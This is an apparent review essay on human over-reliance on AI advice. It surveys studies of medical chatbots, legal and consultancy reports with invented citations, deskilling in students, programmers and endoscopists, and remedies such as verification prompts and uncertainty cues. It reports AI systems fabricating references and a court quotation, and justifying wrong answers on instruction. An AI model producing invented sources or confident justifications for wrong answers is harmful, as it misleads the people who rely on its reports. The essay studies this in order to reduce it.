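Many patients now consult a chatbot before contacting a doctor. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a 2026 poll in which 32 percent of American adults said they had used one for health information in the past 12 months. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health for this purpose in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, researchers gave it written cases. It recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6 percent of the clear emergencies, and too urgent in 64.8 percent of the cases that people could have treated at home. These errors could be dangerous if patients follow the advice, but no patients took part in the test.

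In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how people use medical advice from language models. They gave medical scenarios to 1,298 adults in Britain and asked them which conditions might be involved and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each had to consult one model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all of which are now old. The fourth group could use whatever they normally would at home, and mostly relied on a search engine or what they already knew.

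When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and the right course of action in 56.3 percent. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5 percent of cases, significantly less often than people who didn't use a model. They chose the right course of action in less than 44.2 percent of cases, about as often as the group without a model.

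Over-reliance explains little of this. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 percent of conversations, partly because users left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only some of the symptoms. About half of the relevant conditions the models mentioned were missing from users' final answers. Of the conditions the models suggested, 34.0 percent were correct, compared with 38.7 percent of those users finally listed, so users were little better than chance at picking out the good suggestions. In Guo and colleagues' framework, this looks more like discrimination loss, which comes from failing to tell good advice from bad, than like too much reliance.

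Systems theory fits best of the four accounts. A user described some of the symptoms, the model's reply fitted that description, and the conversation could continue even though both sides were missing something important. In the most alarming example, two users sent very similar descriptions of bleeding around the brain. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other received advice to lie down in a dark room.

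*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment at a large Chinese hospital that covered more than 10,000 outpatient visits and randomly offered some patients a chatbot before their appointments. The chatbot attached warnings to 87.6 percent of its mentions of antibiotics and 90.8 percent of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine, but it recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5 percent of the time. Offering the chatbot lowered the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87 percent, and raised the share that included a test by 2.7 points, from 23 percent. Only 17 percent of patients offered the chatbot used it, so the effect on users was about six times as large.

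The researchers found no worse short-term outcomes, but they can't say whether patients were better or worse off overall. Some of the missing prescriptions may have been unnecessary and others useful. The result therefore can't count as over-reliance when judged by outcomes, but it does show that a chatbot's tendencies can spread to a professional's decisions. The changes occurred mostly among doctors who said they were open to patients' input. This also fits the systems-theory account, since the chatbot gave patients something to say in their next conversation.

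### A consultancy's invented references

In July 2025 the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a review of the system that penalizes welfare recipients who miss appointments or other obligations. The department had commissioned it from Deloitte for about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, a legal scholar at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review cited works that did not exist, some attributed to real academics. The review also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October the department published a corrected version, in which Deloitte disclosed that it had used GPT-4o. Deloitte agreed to repay the final installment of its fee. The department said the recommendations had not changed.

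Deloitte resembles the employee in Huang and colleagues' model, who saves the effort of checking while someone else bears most of the loss from an error. The repayment shifted some of that loss back to Deloitte, but only because an outsider happened to know the field well enough to doubt the references. A firm that expects few such readers has little reason to look up every footnote. The systems-theory account also fits, because a correctly formatted reference lets a reader move on without checking it. The recommendations survived, which may mean the invented works had never supported them.

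Publicity has not stopped such errors. In June 2026, *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...* (Hale, 2026) described the same problem in a report on AI from another large firm.

### Logs of ordinary use

Court cases and scandals reveal only failures that someone noticed, while conversation logs include everything users typed, whether or not anything went wrong. Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* (2026) searched 9,830 conversations with its model Claude from one week in January 2026 for 11 behaviors, such as clarifying a goal or checking a fact. About 12 percent of the conversations produced a finished-looking item, such as a document, an app or code. In those, users gave more detailed instructions but were less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2 percentage points), check facts (by 3.7) or question the model's reasoning (by 3.1).

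The fluency account predicts that people will check polished answers less, and these differences fit that prediction. But they are small, and the conversations also differed in subject. Someone who asks for a web page has fewer facts to check than someone who asks about tax, and can test the page by opening it in a browser, which the log does not record. The sample also included only conversations with several exchanges, so it left out people who took the first answer and left, who are the most likely to have checked nothing.

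In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used a model to screen about 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the exchange could distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. In about one conversation in 2,100, they found a severe case involving value judgments, where the user handed over a moral or personal decision, for instance by asking whether a partner was in the wrong and accepting the model's answer. Severe cases involving actions, where users let the model decide what to do or write, appeared in about one in 6,000. Mild cases were much more common, at one in 50 to one in 70. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and users tended to rate conversations with potential for distortion more favorably than others.

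Some users seemed to send personal messages exactly as the model had drafted them. Sariyar's user, by contrast, revises a refusal several times before sending it. Handing over a judgment about one's own values fits Shaw and Nave's description of surrender better than copying the answer to a trick question does. But these ratings come from a model that read only the text, and they estimate what a conversation could lead to. The researchers did not know what most users thought beforehand or did afterward, and someone who asks a model "What should I do?" may also be asking three friends.

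Rates per conversation may also understate gradual change. Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, propose that people may check less and narrow their questions over many conversations, none of which looks alarming alone. They present a framework without new data, and testing it would require following the same users for months.

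### How many unchecked answers were right?

Charlotin's 2,334 cases prove that unchecked answers do harm. To find out how often, we would need to divide the failures by all the answers that people accepted unchecked, including those that turned out to be right, and nobody has counted those. LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are* divides by the number of American court cases since January 2023 instead, and arrives at one documented invention per 41,000 cases. It acknowledges that this misses inventions that nobody caught, and that most of those cases may have involved no AI. Both can be put into a formula:

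rate in AI-assisted cases = documented rate ÷ (share of cases using AI × share of inventions caught)

If half of the cases involved AI and courts caught half of the inventions, the rate would be one in 10,250. If a tenth of the cases involved AI and courts caught one invention in 20, it would be one in 205, or 50 times as high. Surveys don't narrow this range much. Bloomberg Law's *Paying Hidden ‘AI Tax’ May Help Lawyers Stop the Slop* (2025) reports that nearly 70 percent of surveyed lawyers use AI in legal research, but it doesn't report how many of their cases involve it. Even a precise rate would average over lawyers who checked every citation and those who checked none.

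For *A Typology of Typos*, Benjamin Sobel, Brandon Liu and Sunoo Park examined citations in millions of legal filings from 2015 to 2025. They found that roughly 6 percent were defective every year, with no spike after chatbots arrived, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026). Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things considered".

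The absence of a spike is weaker evidence than it sounds. If one citation in 1,000 were now invented, the share of defective citations would rise only from 6.0 to about 6.1 percent. That rise would be easy to miss, but it would mean 1,000 invented cases in every million citations. The sample also ends in 2025, while about 60 percent of the cases in Charlotin's database date from 2026. Sobel and colleagues add that an invented citation and a human slip can look the same, so no one can sort them reliably at this scale. The 6 percent is still a useful baseline because it shows that lawyers also made errors when working without a model.

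Failure rates are easier to estimate in medicine, because researchers there record the successes too. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians who saw CORA's advice abandoned 23 right answers and corrected 110 wrong ones. A database like Charlotin's would include only the 23 abandoned answers.

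## Whether delegation weakens the ability to check

A physician needs to know something about a disease to recognize that a chatbot's diagnosis is wrong, and physicians learn much of what they know by diagnosing patients themselves. If a model takes over that work, they may lose the knowledge they need to catch its mistakes.

Suppose an accountant working alone makes a mistake in 5 of 100 tax returns. A model makes a mistake in 10 of 100, but the accountant checks its work and fixes 6, so 4 get through. After two years of this, the accountant is out of practice, catches only 3 of the model's 10 mistakes, and would make a mistake in 10 of 100 returns if working alone.

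| Wrong returns per 100 | Accountant alone | Model, with the accountant checking |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5 | 4 |
| Two years later, same model | 10 | 7 |
| Two years later, a model that errs half as often | 10 | 3.5 |

If the model doesn't improve, clients end up worse off than before the accountant started using it, when 5 in 100 returns were wrong. But delegating is more accurate than working alone at both dates, so an accountant who always picks the more accurate method has no reason to stop. If the model improves quickly enough, clients benefit even though the accountant has become worse at the job.

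*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar loop involving effort. People who have seen a model finish a task in seconds may come to expect such tasks to be that quick. Working unaided then feels harder, which makes delegating more attractive the next time. People who seldom work alone also get few chances to find out what they can do.

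Both loops could be weaker in reality than in theory. Checking is a kind of practice, since an accountant who reviews 100 returns for mistakes is still thinking about tax. Some checks also need little skill, such as looking up whether a court case exists.

### Worse without the model, or worse than before?

People usually do worse when they lose access to a good tool, but that doesn't mean they have lost a skill. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, separates two quantities that are easy to confuse:

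tool-removal cost = accuracy now with the tool − accuracy now without it

transfer effect = later unaided accuracy after practice with AI − later unaided accuracy after some other activity

Only the transfer effect measures how using the tool has affected people, and it depends on which activity tool use is compared with. In Trattner's invented example, people score 70 percent after practicing with AI, 70 percent after practicing alone and 60 percent after no practice. The transfer effect is zero compared with practicing alone, but 10 percentage points compared with not practicing. A negative transfer effect shows only that people ended up behind the comparison group, and they may still have improved. To show that a skill has declined, researchers also need comparable tests of the same people before and after they use the tool.

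Trattner adds that the later test should use new material and come after a delay, for example one or two weeks. Few of the experiments on language models do this. Most test people within an hour of using the model, on something they were still learning.

### Fractions after GPT-5

Liu and colleagues ran three randomized experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. In Experiment 1, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. About half of them could use GPT-5 on the first 12. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get the solution. It then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

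The AI group solved 57 percent of the last three problems and skipped 20 percent, while the controls solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge a selection problem. To remove people who couldn't do fractions, they excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. Controls who couldn't do fractions failed this test, but people with GPT-5 could pass it by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 26 percent of the controls and only 3 percent of the AI group, so the AI group probably kept the kind of weak participants that the control group lost. In the extreme case, if the researchers had also removed 26 percent of the AI group and the extra people removed had all scored zero, the rest would have averaged about 75 percent, which would close the whole gap.

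Experiment 2, with 667 people, corrected this. Everyone took a pretest of three easy problems without help, and the researchers used the results to decide whom to exclude. This time they removed 12 percent of the AI group and 13 percent of the controls. The controls also had a sidebar showing solutions they had already seen, and it disappeared before the last three problems. The gap in scores shrank to six points but was still statistically significant, while the difference in skipping was not.

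In Experiment 3, 201 people answered reading questions from practice materials for the SAT, an American college entrance exam. The AI group had access to GPT-5 for five questions, then answered three without it. Both differences were significant.

| Last three problems | Solved, AI group | Solved, controls | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
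| Experiment 2, fractions | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Experiment 3, reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

Skipped problems count as unsolved, so part of each gap comes from giving up. But the AI groups also did worse on the problems they attempted, solving roughly 71, 79 and 83 percent in the three experiments, compared with 83, 83 and 90 percent for the controls.

In Experiment 2, the loss was mostly among the 61 percent of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 percent of the last three problems and skipped 13 percent. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, about the same as the controls.

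People chose how to use the assistant, so these groups may have differed from the start. Those who said they never used it solved 89 percent, although they and the controls had both worked without help. They were probably better at fractions or more motivated than the controls. The pretest showed no significant differences between the groups, but its three easy problems couldn't distinguish good students from very good ones. The randomized comparison gives the pattern some support. If the whole six-point loss fell on the 61 percent who mainly asked for answers, that group would have lost about 10 points, close to the 12-point difference between them and the controls.

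Fifteen minutes is too short a time for people to forget how to multiply fractions. The control group had just worked through 11 problems by themselves, while many people in the AI group had copied the answers. Losing the assistant may also have annoyed people who had no financial reason to keep trying. The experiments show that a short period of copying lowers performance immediately afterward. Liu and colleagues say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or whether it grows with daily use.

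### Students and programmers

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in the fall of 2023. The students took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions, and their results counted toward their grades. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practiced, and then they took a closed-book exam on similar problems. The researchers assigned whole classes to practice with their books and notes, with a chatbot called GPT Base, or with one called GPT Tutor. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4. GPT Base worked like ordinary ChatGPT. GPT Tutor had the correct solutions and advice from teachers in its instructions, and gave hints instead of answers.

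GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 percent and GPT Tutor raised them by 127 percent. On the exam, students who had used GPT Base scored 17 percent lower than the controls, while those who had used GPT Tutor scored about the same. The controls averaged 32 out of 100, so the 17 percent difference is 5.4 points.

An earlier version of *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports that GPT Base was right only 51 percent of the time when asked for the answer. Students often failed to notice its mistakes. The researchers estimate that students with GPT Base scored about 9 points lower than the controls on practice problems where its reasoning was always wrong, and 36 points higher on problems it always got right. They nevertheless attribute the lower exam scores mainly to students using the chatbot as a crutch, not to its errors. The students who had used GPT Base did not think they had learned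 less, which would make it harder for them to correct the habit.

Shen and Tamkin ran a smaller experiment with 52 programmers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). Each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using Trio, a library of ready-made code new to them. Half could use a GPT-4o assistant. The AI group was not significantly faster and scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz afterward. The paper calls this 17 percent, though 4.15 out of 27 is about 15 percent. Participants were paid a flat fee and told to finish as fast as they could, so they had less reason to learn the library than they would at work.

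Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI group and found six ways of using the assistant. Four people who delegated all the coding averaged 39 percent on the quiz, and seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65 percent. Four people who repeatedly asked the assistant to fix or verify their code had the lowest average, 24 percent. With only four people in that group, they may have scored lowest because they found the tasks hardest rather than because they delegated the checking.

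In a pilot for the experiment, about 35 percent of the people in the group without AI used it anyway, and roughly a quarter still did after a stricter warning. Shen and Tamkin changed platforms and checked screen recordings. In online experiments that only ask people not to use AI, some of the scores recorded as unaided may come from people who used it.

People can also learn from a model. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people, in which help written by ChatGPT produced learning gains of 17 percent in mathematics, compared with 1.85 percent without help. Bastani and colleagues used a harder comparison, because their controls had books, notes and a teacher's review. The results are still compatible, because the GPT-4 students who could ask for the answer did worse than the controls, but those who received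 hints did not.

### Beyond a single session

In one of the longest studies, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) followed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in a Chinese county for 30 months. After students began using AI, their homework scores rose by 18 percent and their homework time fell by 30 percent (from 64 minutes to 45, according to The Decoder). But their scores on monthly closed-book exams fell by 20 percent within six months. Scores fell by 18 percent on the high school entrance exam and by 24 percent on the college entrance exam, and the full loss appeared only after about two years.

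Students decided for themselves when to start using AI, so Strömberg and colleagues compared how each student's scores changed after starting with how scores changed over the same period among students who had not started. This removes the influence of fixed differences between the groups, such as ability, but not of causes that arise at the same time as AI use. A student who loses interest in school may start copying homework from AI and also do worse on exams, and the estimated effect of AI would then include the whole decline.

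The two-year result also depends on early adopters, who are an unusual group. The data begin in 2022, according to the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, so they end by mid-2025. AI use jumped in September 2024 and January 2025, so many of the students had used it for less than a year by then, and only early adopters had used it for two.

The losses were concentrated among the roughly 80 percent of AI users who finished their homework unusually fast and got high marks for it. Strömberg and colleagues report small losses for users who spent about as long on homework as other students did. This matches the difference between asking for answers and asking for hints in Liu and colleagues' second experiment. In both studies, students chose how to use AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* used eleven quarters of data from a mathematics platform and also found that students studied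 less and learned less. It compared problems that AI could do more or less easily, and supervised work with unsupervised work, so it didn't have to compare students who chose AI with those who didn't.

Schoolchildren are still acquiring these skills. The best-known evidence on the loss of existing skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths called adenomas that can become cancer. The AI used in this work recognizes images and is not a language model. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, looked for direct evidence of lost skill and found one study, by Budzyń and colleagues. They studied 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI, comparing those from the three months before their clinics introduced it with those from the three months after. The share in which the doctor found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to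 22.4 percent.

AI may not have caused the six-point fall. The patients seen without AI after its introduction may have differed from those seen before, seasonal changes could also have contributed, and there was no comparison group of doctors who never had the software. If AI did cause it, a fall that large in a few months would be alarming.

A larger Norwegian trial did not find a decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of detection software. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

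| Found a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes both a fall to about 23 percent and a rise to about 31 percent, so the trial doesn't rule out a moderate loss. The software also didn't help them find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors benefited, but three of the seven performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

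Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, even report that doctors who trained with such software got better results later, though they studied only six doctors. On this evidence, routine use of AI may weaken an expert's skill, but nobody has established that it does. Evidence from aviation makes the risk plausible. Trattner cites research showing that pilots in highly automated cockpits lose skills they don't practice, especially mental ones such as navigation and remembering procedures.

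### Surveys and brain recordings

Three widely cited studies from 2025 provide weaker evidence. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who reported putting less effort into critical thinking when they used AI. People use AI to save effort, so these reports don't show that anyone became less able to think critically. As Trattner points out, the workers described their experience, but nobody tested their skills. Self-reports may also be inaccurate, since the students in Bastani and colleagues' study misjudged how much they had learned.

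In *AI Tools in Society*, Gerlich found that people who used AI more often scored lower on measures of critical thinking. The relationship could run in either direction, because people who dislike or struggle with critical thinking have more reason to hand it to a chatbot. Education or age could also affect both AI use and critical thinking.

For *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna and colleagues recorded the brain activity of people writing essays, some with ChatGPT. They use the term "cognitive debt" for harm that builds up as people rely on it. Liu and colleagues list this study among those with small samples, in which a few unusual people can change the result. People who use ChatGPT for part of an essay do less of the writing, so their brain activity should differ at the time even if they lose no ability. To find out whether they have lost any, researchers have to compare their later writing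 with that of people who practiced without ChatGPT.

Later performance is hard to interpret if people chose whether to use AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, while those who had not asked solved 3.86. The people who asked may have been slower in the first place, so the researchers also modeled each person's initial ability.

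### Skills people can afford to lose

Few adults can still work out a square root by hand, and hardly anyone is worse off for it. Calculators are almost never wrong. Most errors come from pressing the wrong key, and a rough estimate catches many of them. Someone who multiplies 19 by 21 and gets 3,990 should notice that the answer ought to be near 400, which takes a sense of size but not long multiplication.

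The same could become true of much of what people delegate to language models. Shen and Tamkin accept this for part of programming, and they left code-writing questions out of their quiz because a programmer can easily correct a syntax mistake by searching or asking an AI. Exam results such as those from China measure what students can do without AI, and a critic could reply that most of these students will always have AI.

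Liu and colleagues answer that other skills depend on simple ones. A calculator can add fractions, but a student who doesn't understand them will struggle with algebra. This argument is strong for children and beginners, but much weaker for a 50-year-old who learned algebra long ago and wants help with a recipe.

Delegating doesn't always reduce skill. Trattner describes an experiment by Karny and colleagues in which AI helped people make a series of decisions. People did better while they had the help, and afterward the researchers found no loss of skill and no sign that people had learned from it. Delegating to a model, like delegating to an accountant, remains worthwhile if people keep the skill or no longer need it.

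### Doing a task and finding the mistake

Doing a task and finding mistakes in it are different skills. Someone who couldn't write a detective novel can still spot a contradiction in one, and a good writer can be a poor proofreader. Bastani and colleagues argue that people who don't learn a skill may lack the expertise to check a model's work. That seems right for mathematical proofs, but it's unclear how far it holds in other fields, because few studies measure checking separately.

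In colonoscopy, checking the software takes nearly the same skill as doing the task, because a doctor can catch a polyp that the software missed only by seeing it unaided. In programming, the two skills are easier to separate. Shen and Tamkin's quiz included questions on debugging (finding and explaining errors in code), reading code and understanding concepts. The AI group trailed the control group most on debugging and least on reading code. Shen and Tamkin suggest that the control group learned to debug by making mistakes, since its typical member ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical person with AI.

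This is the best experimental evidence that delegating can leave people less able to check, although the researchers did not plan the comparison, and it rests on a short quiz taken by 52 people. It also concerns people failing to acquire a skill, so it doesn't show that an experienced programmer who starts delegating will become worse at finding errors.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 67 people could tell real news items from fake ones in three sessions over four weeks. Each item was a headline with a picture. In each session, people judged four items alone, discussed them with a GPT-4o chatbot, and then judged new items alone. The discussions raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points. But accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in the first session, almost entirely because people missed more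 fakes.

Rani and colleagues conclude that AI may damage the ability to detect misinformation in the long run. But accuracy at the start of each session, before people used the chatbot, had fallen by only 6.8 points by week 4, and this drop was not statistically significant. A lasting loss of skill should have appeared in those scores too. People may instead have been tired or bored by the end of the later sessions. The study also had no group that judged news for four weeks without AI, so it can't show that the chatbot caused either decline.

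Judging news also differs somewhat from checking a chatbot. Rani and colleagues had removed the items their system misjudged in testing, so participants had few of its errors to catch. People might become worse at recognizing fake pictures and still learn when to doubt a chatbot, or the reverse.

Usage data can't fill this gap. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that companies' records show which tasks people give to AI, but not whether those people could do the tasks alone. Fan proposes linking consenting users' records to independent tests of their abilities, while randomly varying whether the AI gives them answers, hints or feedback. For the accountant, the tests would need some returns to prepare alone and others to check, prepared by a model and containing known mistakes. If people who delegated got worse at preparing returns but still found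 as many of the mistakes, they would have lost a skill without becoming worse at checking.

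## What reduces over-reliance

Anything that makes people more suspicious of a model will lower the number of wrong answers they accept. It may also make them reject right answers, and it usually takes up their time or annoys them. Suppose a warning cuts the share of wrong answers that people accept by 20 percentage points and raises the share of right answers they reject by 5 points. Over 100 answers from a model that is right half the time, the warning prevents 10 accepted errors and makes people reject 2.5 more right answers. If the model is right 95 percent of the time, the warning prevents one accepted error and makes people reject almost five more right answers. Experimenters mostly test remedies on models that are wrong 30 to 60 percent of the time, which makes the remedies look better than they would with a more accurate model.

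### Questions that make people think

According to the dual-process account, people make mistakes because they get a ready answer before they start thinking. The remedy is to delay the answer or interrupt the reader, which researchers call cognitive forcing. The idea was first used in medicine and aviation, in checklists and pauses before a diagnosis.

In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested ways to make people think before accepting an AI's suggestions. About 200 online participants had help from a simulated AI. Some had to answer before seeing its suggestion, some had to click to see it, and some had to wait for it. According to *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* in Communications of the ACM, these people did better when the AI was wrong than people who got explanations, but they disliked the interruptions. The interruptions were most helpful to people who already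 tended to enjoy effortful thinking, although those who don't seem to need more help.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing on longer tasks. They had 214 people review plans and drafts that GPT-4o, now an old model, had produced for five writing tasks, including analyzing product reviews. Three of the plans had a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving a final judgment, one group had to say what the AI had assumed in a step of the plan. A second group had to pick the most important step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group answered both questions, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

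People who answered the question about assumptions missed the fewest errors, and those who answered the what-if question missed the most. The difference between these two groups was the only statistically significant one in over-reliance, so neither question was clearly better than clicking "Proceed" at reducing missed errors. The assumptions group also rejected the fewest good drafts, though not significantly fewer. All four groups rated their overall mental workload similarly.

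A second analysis in the same paper, which adjusts for differences between participants, seems to contradict this. It puts the assumptions group's odds of a correct judgment at less than half of the control group's. But it also ranks the four groups in the exact reverse of their order in the raw data, and it shows people doing better on the flawed drafts, while the raw data show them doing worse. Most likely, the analysis predicted wrong judgments instead of right ones. If so, the assumptions question worked better than no question, and the experiment is better evidence for forcing than the paper claims.

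*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) measured both kinds of mistake. Its 400 participants answered two hard law-school admission questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars. Everyone answered alone first, then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answer. Some saw the plain advice, while others saw it with a reminder to verify it, saw it with uncertain words highlighted, or saw only the reasoning, without the final answer. The table covers the law-school questions on which participants' first answers differed from the advice.

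| Form of the advice | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 34% | 56% |
| With a reminder to verify | 29% | 44% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 48% | 38% |
| Final answer left out | 42% | 37% |

All three changes lowered acceptance of wrong advice. Only the reminder did so without raising rejection of right advice, although none of the differences in rejection was statistically significant. The reminder added little time, while leaving out the answer added much more, especially for the jars, where people had to do the last calculation themselves. On the jars, no version made people significantly better at telling right advice from wrong, and none significantly improved final accuracy on either task.

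*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites this experiment as evidence that warnings change people's awareness more readily than their behavior. The law-school results suggest otherwise, since the plainest warning worked best. But each person saw it only four times, and Bo and colleagues caution that people may learn to ignore a warning that appears under every answer.

Hiding the model's answer can also make people much less accurate. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared people who saw the model's two most likely answers with people who solved parts of the problem without seeing any of its answers. The second group's accuracy was 25.1 points lower on questions the model got right and not significantly different on questions it got wrong.

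### Cheaper checks and costlier errors

The rational-choice account implies that people will check more if checking takes less effort or errors have worse consequences for them. Irons, Cooper and colleagues tested the first idea in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026). They asked 162 people to judge answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from news articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place. About 30 percent of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, a second had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had a model's explanation of the answer. The rejection and acceptance rates below are calculated from the published averages.

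| What people could consult | Time per correct judgment | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 9% | 26% | 86% |
| Three paragraphs | 33 seconds | 16% | 19% | 83% |
| Model's explanation | 25 seconds | 2% | 60% | 81% |

The paragraphs saved 13 seconds per answer and made people stricter. The explanations saved more time, but people who read them missed most of the errors, partly because the researchers had told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. Irons and colleagues suggest that people could form their own judgment from the paragraphs, whereas the explanations presented one for them to accept.

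The overall differences in accuracy were not significant, and they depend on how often the AI is right. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 95 percent of the time, their accuracy would be about 90 percent with the article, 84 percent with the paragraphs and 95 percent with the explanation. Accepting every answer without reading anything would also be 95 percent accurate, so this result wouldn't make the explanation a good check.

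An easy check helps only if people use it. *VizCopilot* (2025) describes a tool that helps office workers inspect the material behind a chatbot's answers. The workers were less likely to check when a request felt simple, and they were often wrong about whether it was simple.

Feedback could reduce over-reliance. In Shaw and Nave's third study, pay and feedback together doubled the rate at which people overrode faulty advice, without making them reject more good advice. Outside an experiment, though, people often learn the right answer late or never. Airports solve a similar problem by inserting images of fake weapons into baggage scans and telling screeners which ones they missed. An office could likewise insert a few known errors into the drafts its staff review, then tell them which ones they missed.

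Accountability gives people more to lose from an error. Skitka and her colleagues reported in 2000 that people made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Huang and colleagues' formulas show what this could mean at work. In their example, the worker who is poor at checking (efficiency 0.5, skill 0.1) loses 6 from a failed task and delegates without checking. If the loss rises to about 14.4, checking becomes worthwhile. Above about 17, the worker does better by hand and stops delegating. The employer's payoff then rises from 4.9 to 6.75, before counting any penalties it collects, but the worker's falls from 3.1 to below zero. Accountability therefore reduces this worker's over-reliance mainly by making them stop using the model, and it may also make them leave the job.

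### Wording that shows doubt

If readers mistake confident wording for knowledge, a model should say when it is unsure. In a 2024 experiment with 404 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had a fictional AI search engine answer medical questions. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with it less and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Steyvers and colleagues' results also suggest that people are better at judging whether an answer is right when its wording matches the model's confidence.

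Newer tests are less encouraging. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people medical answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. One group saw no sign of uncertainty. The others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or highlighting on uncertain words.

| Sign of uncertainty | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
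|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% |
| One score for the answer | 76.6% | 55.1% |
| A score for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% |
| Highlighted words | 88.6% | 57.3% |

Highlighting made people agree with the model more often overall, whereas in Bo and colleagues' experiment it made them agree less. Participants in that experiment had already committed to an answer, which may have made them readier to use the highlighting as a reason to keep that answer. Other readers may treat unhighlighted words as confirmed. The highlighting is also easy to misread because it marks uncertainty about which word comes next. A model can give "large" and "big" similar probabilities even when the fact is not in doubt.

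People who saw scores for each step seem to have used them instead of checking the answers. They clicked on sources for 32 percent of questions, compared with 56 percent in the group without any scores, and searched the web less too. Accuracy was about the same in all four groups, at 62 to 66 percent. The model often underestimated its own uncertainty, so better estimates might have helped more. Raees and Papangelis also list displays of AI uncertainty among the remedies that had no effect on reliance in the experiments they reviewed.

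Explaining why an AI is uncertain may not help either. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Some read an explanation of the verdict, others read which parts of the evidence made the system more or less certain, and the rest saw only the verdict and a percentage. People used 73 percent of the right verdicts and 36 percent of the wrong ones, and the type of explanation made no significant difference.

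People opened all the evidence 83 percent of the time when they had no explanation, but only 55 to 57 percent of the time when they had one. They also used 63 percent of the verdicts with high stated certainty and 47 percent of those with low certainty. The researchers had balanced the claims so that certainty was unrelated to whether the verdict was right, but people had no way of knowing this. Stated certainty can therefore mislead people as easily as it can help them.

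### Separating drafts from claims

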